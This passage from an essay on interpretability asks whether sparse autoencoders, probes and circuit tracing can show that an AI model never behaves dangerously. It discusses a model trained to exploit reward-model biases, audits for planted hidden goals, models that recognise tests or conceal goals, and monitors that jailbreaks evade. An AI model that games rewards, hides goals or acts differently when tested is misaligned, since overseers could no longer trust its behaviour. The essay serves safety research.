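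a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

The model can tolerate this interference if the three features are rarely active together. It is a serious problem for researchers, because they can't find one feature, remove its direction and look for the others in what remains. Removing the first feature's direction flattens the other two onto a single line, pointing opposite ways, so they cancel out when both are equally active.

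Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attempts to recover the overlapping directions, and the set of features that one of them learns is called a dictionary. To argue from a dictionary that a behaviour never occurs, researchers would need four things:

- a complete list, with no feature missing
- correct labels, which describe everything that activates each feature
- known interactions, both among the features and between them and the output
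- no unexplained remainder that could affect the behaviour.

### How complete the lists are

Anthropic has found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic has found about 3% of the model's features at best. The billion is a guess, since nobody knows how to count the features that haven't been found.

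The total number of features in a model could be estimated from the overlap between two dictionaries, as ecologists estimate a fish population from the overlap between two samples, but the estimate would be too low. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points generally contain some different features. Suppose each has 1,000 features and they share 300. If both were random samples of the model's true features, the total would be about 1,000 × 1,000/300, or 3,300. But training is more likely to find common features than rare ones, so both dictionaries would tend to miss the same rare features.

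Researchers can measure completeness directly on synthetic data, because they know its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs this way. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data.

An example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose there are 100 independent features of equal strength, of which 8 are active half the time and 92 are active 1% of the time. Each feature's variance is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the time it is active. A dictionary that found only the 8 common features could therefore account for 69% of the total variance.

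A feature that is active on one input in a million contributes about 250,000 times less variance than one that is active half the time. Leaving it out of a dictionary could have almost no effect on the dictionary's score, so training would create almost no pressure to include it. If the feature detected a rare trigger for harmful behaviour, it would be the most important one to find.

### Labels, interactions and the remainder

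Labels tend to be least reliable when a feature is only weakly active, because researchers often base them on the inputs that activate it most. In experiments on small networks, the researchers who proposed enumerative safety found many neurons with one strong "primary" feature and several weaker ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations would come from the primary feature, while its lower activations would come from a mixture of features. Sparse autoencoders should separate these features, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that small activations of autoencoder features often don't seem interpretable either.

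Even a correct label may not show which part of a feature's meaning matters for a given prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers particular prompts. One of the features the model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part of that meaning is irrelevant to this question but could matter a great deal to another.

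Lindsey and colleagues studied the model through a replacement network with 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and how those features influenced one another. The 30 million features form about 450 trillion possible pairs, too many to inspect by hand. A program could calculate many of the connections from the weights, but not all, because attention moves information between tokens differently on each prompt. The graphs take the model's attention pattern as given and do not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

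A model may also produce a harmful output without any feature whose label sounds harmful. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, including some for herbs, contributed more, apparently because training had connected them directly to "chocolate". Someone who checked every feature related to reward models would have missed most of what produced the answer.

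The remainder can be large, as it was for GPT-4's sparse autoencoder, and Smith and colleagues found that it can contain information relevant to safety. They trained some simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity and others to detect them from a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of that activity. The classifiers that used the reconstruction did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

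Lindsey and colleagues include the remainder in their graphs as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The proportion might be higher with a more recent method, but enumerative safety requires identifying every mechanism that could affect the behaviour, on every prompt.

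### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

Incomplete explanations can still establish that a mechanism exists. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it could be recalling a memorised sentence or first working out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

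This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step on this prompt, however much of the network remains unexplained. It does not rule out other mechanisms, and in the same graph some Dallas features support "Austin" without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

Intervention results also need careful interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network fixed while they change a feature, so some of the effects inside that part are guaranteed to agree with the graph and don't test it independently. They put most weight on changes in the model's final output. But pushing the network into a state that no real prompt produces could also change the output, which is one reason why the specific answer the explanation predicts, "Sacramento", is much better evidence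 than gibberish would have been.

Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible rhymes before it starts the second line. They saw these features in about half the poems they investigated. We can't tell from the graphs whether the model didn't plan in the other half, or whether it did and the replacement network has no features for the words it planned.

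An intervention that succeeds on a single input is enough to show that a mechanism operates somewhere, but a claim that a model never plans to deceive covers every mechanism and every input. The same tools can therefore provide strong evidence that a mechanism exists and very little evidence that a model never plans to deceive.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | an intervention on the original model that changes its output as predicted | other mechanisms, and other inputs |
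| A component suffices on a task | the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, on a stated dataset | other wordings, rare inputs, and what the component does in the intact model |
| A monitor catches a known pattern at a measured rate | correct labels for examples it was not trained on, and counts of misses and false alarms | new patterns, and attackers who adapt to the monitor |
| A behaviour never occurs | a proof for every input in a stated domain, or a complete account of the features with a proven limit on the remainder | inputs outside the domain, and harms outside the specification |

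Researchers can collect the evidence for the first three claims by running experiments. The failures of task circuits on rare inputs show that confirming the second claim, however many times, does not establish the fourth.

### What a monitor can promise

The third claim may be the most useful in practice. Developers often need to know whether a request is harmful before they let a model answer it, and they can measure how often a monitor gets this right. Smith and colleagues chose this task for that reason. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible.

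The researchers compared two kinds of monitor for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal vector, with weights learned from labelled examples. The other used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They hoped that relying on meaningful features would keep the monitor from learning accidental patterns in the training examples, so that it would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

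The researchers trained both monitors on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers then tested the monitors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

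| Monitor | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature | could not fit the training examples | much worse than the probe |
| About 20 sparse-autoencoder features | good | distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising.

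These results do not show that the features are meaningless. The experiment tested whether a classifier works better on unfamiliar inputs when it depends on only a few concepts, and it might not, even with perfect features. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe is combining many. But enumerative safety requires researchers to find whatever in the model corresponds to a dangerous behaviour. Here, Smith and colleagues knew what they were looking for, had thousands of labelled examples and still did better without the dictionary.

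The features did help in one respect, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A probe trained on the original prompts might have learned to detect brackets. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a general weakness of probes, which find whatever correlates with a concept, whether or not the model uses it. The researchers corrected the formatting before comparing the monitors, so the probe benefited from what the autoencoder had found.

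A probe's measured accuracy applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it would not cover a jailbreak invented later. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told a reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. However, he has described himself as "a big convert" to probes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

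False alarms also matter. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. The monitor is still useful if a slower, more accurate system checks the flagged requests, because that system then has to run on only about 1% of the traffic. However, the harmful request that the monitor missed will not get this second check.

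### Interpretability in a safety case

Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument a safety case could make, such as that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Interpretability would be most valuable for the last, where behavioural tests are weakest.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their method might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but would very likely miss some computation that matters for safety. Finding nothing wrong would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

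Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and we run an audit that never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the audit would find the goal, if there is one | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit that finds most problems is therefore very valuable, even though it proves nothing. It is hard to know which row of the table applies, because to measure the detection rate, researchers need models they already know have hidden goals.

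Anthropic has tried this in an exercise, described by Amodei, in which one team introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that audits can work, but researchers would need many such models to estimate a detection rate, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. In the model trained to exploit reward models, for example, the features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. If a model had learned to conceal a goal, the features for that goal might be active less often and so be harder to find.

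Interpretability can also help developers check their other tests. Good test results mean less if the model can recognise that it is being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where activation steering worked better than more complex methods. Steering means adding or subtracting a vector in a model's internal activity to make a concept more or less prominent. Developers can look for a direction that represents "this is a test", subtract it, and see whether the model still behaves well.

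If the model behaves worse when developers suppress its awareness of the test, they have learned something important about their results. If it behaves just as well, they can be somewhat more confident, but the model may have other ways of recognising a test that the subtraction didn't affect. Again, only a reassuring result depends on how complete the method is.

Nanda presents this work as a model for what his team should do. The team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now prefers problems where it can measure success on current models. This approach will probably produce better monitors and audits, but it is less likely to produce the complete account that enumerative safety requires, since the team no longer aims for one.

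### Models built to be understood

Developers might instead train a model that is easier to understand. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that proposed enumerative safety, it is possible to remove superposition from toy models if their performance doesn't matter, but every approach looks very difficult for serious language models.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the weights are exactly zero. In an ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, every neuron receives every input, so there are a million connections to explain. If 99% of the weights are zero, each neuron receives about ten inputs, and a person has some chance of working out what it does. For several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The neurons in the remaining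 circuits often corresponded to natural concepts and had only a few connections between them.

A circuit made of the model's own neurons and connections has an advantage over sparse autoencoders and transcoders because it doesn't rely on a second network that might imitate the model poorly. The list of neurons and connections is also complete from the start. Researchers still have to label the neurons correctly and show that the parts they removed never matter, and they have tested those removals only on the chosen tasks.

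Gao and colleagues report that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and current commercial models are much larger. Ordinary hardware is also designed to multiply full matrices, so scattered zeros do little to speed up the computation.

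Weight-sparse models might be more useful for testing proof methods than for replacing commercial models. Compact proofs weaken when small errors accumulate, and a network with few connections has fewer paths along which errors can build up. Whether this would make the bounds much better for a sparse language model is an open question.

### How much to expect

Amodei, the most prominent optimist, compares the goal to a brain scan that would have a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His main worry is that AI may become extremely powerful before interpretability reaches that point.

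A scan that reliably found most problems would be a great achievement, but it would provide a measured detection rate, not a guarantee on all inputs. Amodei makes a much stronger claim when he suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks". His evidence is that researchers have found features, traced circuits and detected planted flaws. These results all show that something is present, so they support the scan much better than they support the claim about jailbreaks.

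Others still hope for complete reverse engineering. One reader of Nanda's essay proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, with whatever might be hidden in it. As with a program extracted from a network, nobody would have to prove anything about the missing 0.1%. Another reader replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it describes. Another objection was that the understood part could contain a long list of rules that each make sense but have unforeseen effects in combination. People would therefore still have to prove that the rebuilt model was safe, though this might be easier than for the original.

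Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument for this is that a deceptive model can easily say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. In his essay, he replies that this holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour. Interpretability tools also make errors, superposition makes it hard to know what they have missed, and rigorously proving that a model contains no circuit for deception seems extremely hard, even if the model isn't trying to hide one.

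He concludes that neither approach is likely to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence with high reliability, which he puts at something like 99.9%. He would combine them with other imperfect methods. Developers could read the reasoning a model writes before answering, or edit it so that the model believes it has ruled out being in a test. They could also question several copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability adds most if it fails in different cases from the other methods. It seems plausible that it does, because a model trained to give reassuring answers may not have been trained to have reassuring internal activity, but nobody has measured how often the failures coincide.

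In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. The model's weights may fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough to grasp might be a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. Such an explanation could describe the general pattern but would lose the edge cases, where the risks often arise. They also list methods that once looked promising, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

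Their point about edge cases is the most serious of these for guarantees, and it agrees with what happened to the circuits for indirect objects and docstrings. The point about size is weaker, because an explanation that supports a proof only has to cover the property in question, and a computer can check it even if no person can hold it all in mind. They also call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which seems too harsh given that it helped audit teams find planted flaws.

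Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as steering and probes do, and use them to make models more honest or more resistant to attack. The success of linear probes supports their preference. But researchers find these patterns from examples too, so a probe can miss an unfamiliar case just as a circuit analysis can. This approach may well be the better way to build a monitor, but it gives no more reason than a dictionary of features does to conclude that a behaviour never occurs.

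AI systems might change the outlook by doing much of the research. Nanda says he can't predict what the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work would achieve, and mentions that AI systems might inspect every feature in a dictionary in detail. This could largely solve the problem of labels, and perhaps that of interactions. It would not reveal features the dictionary had left out, so the AI systems would also need to find a way to prove that nothing important was missing.
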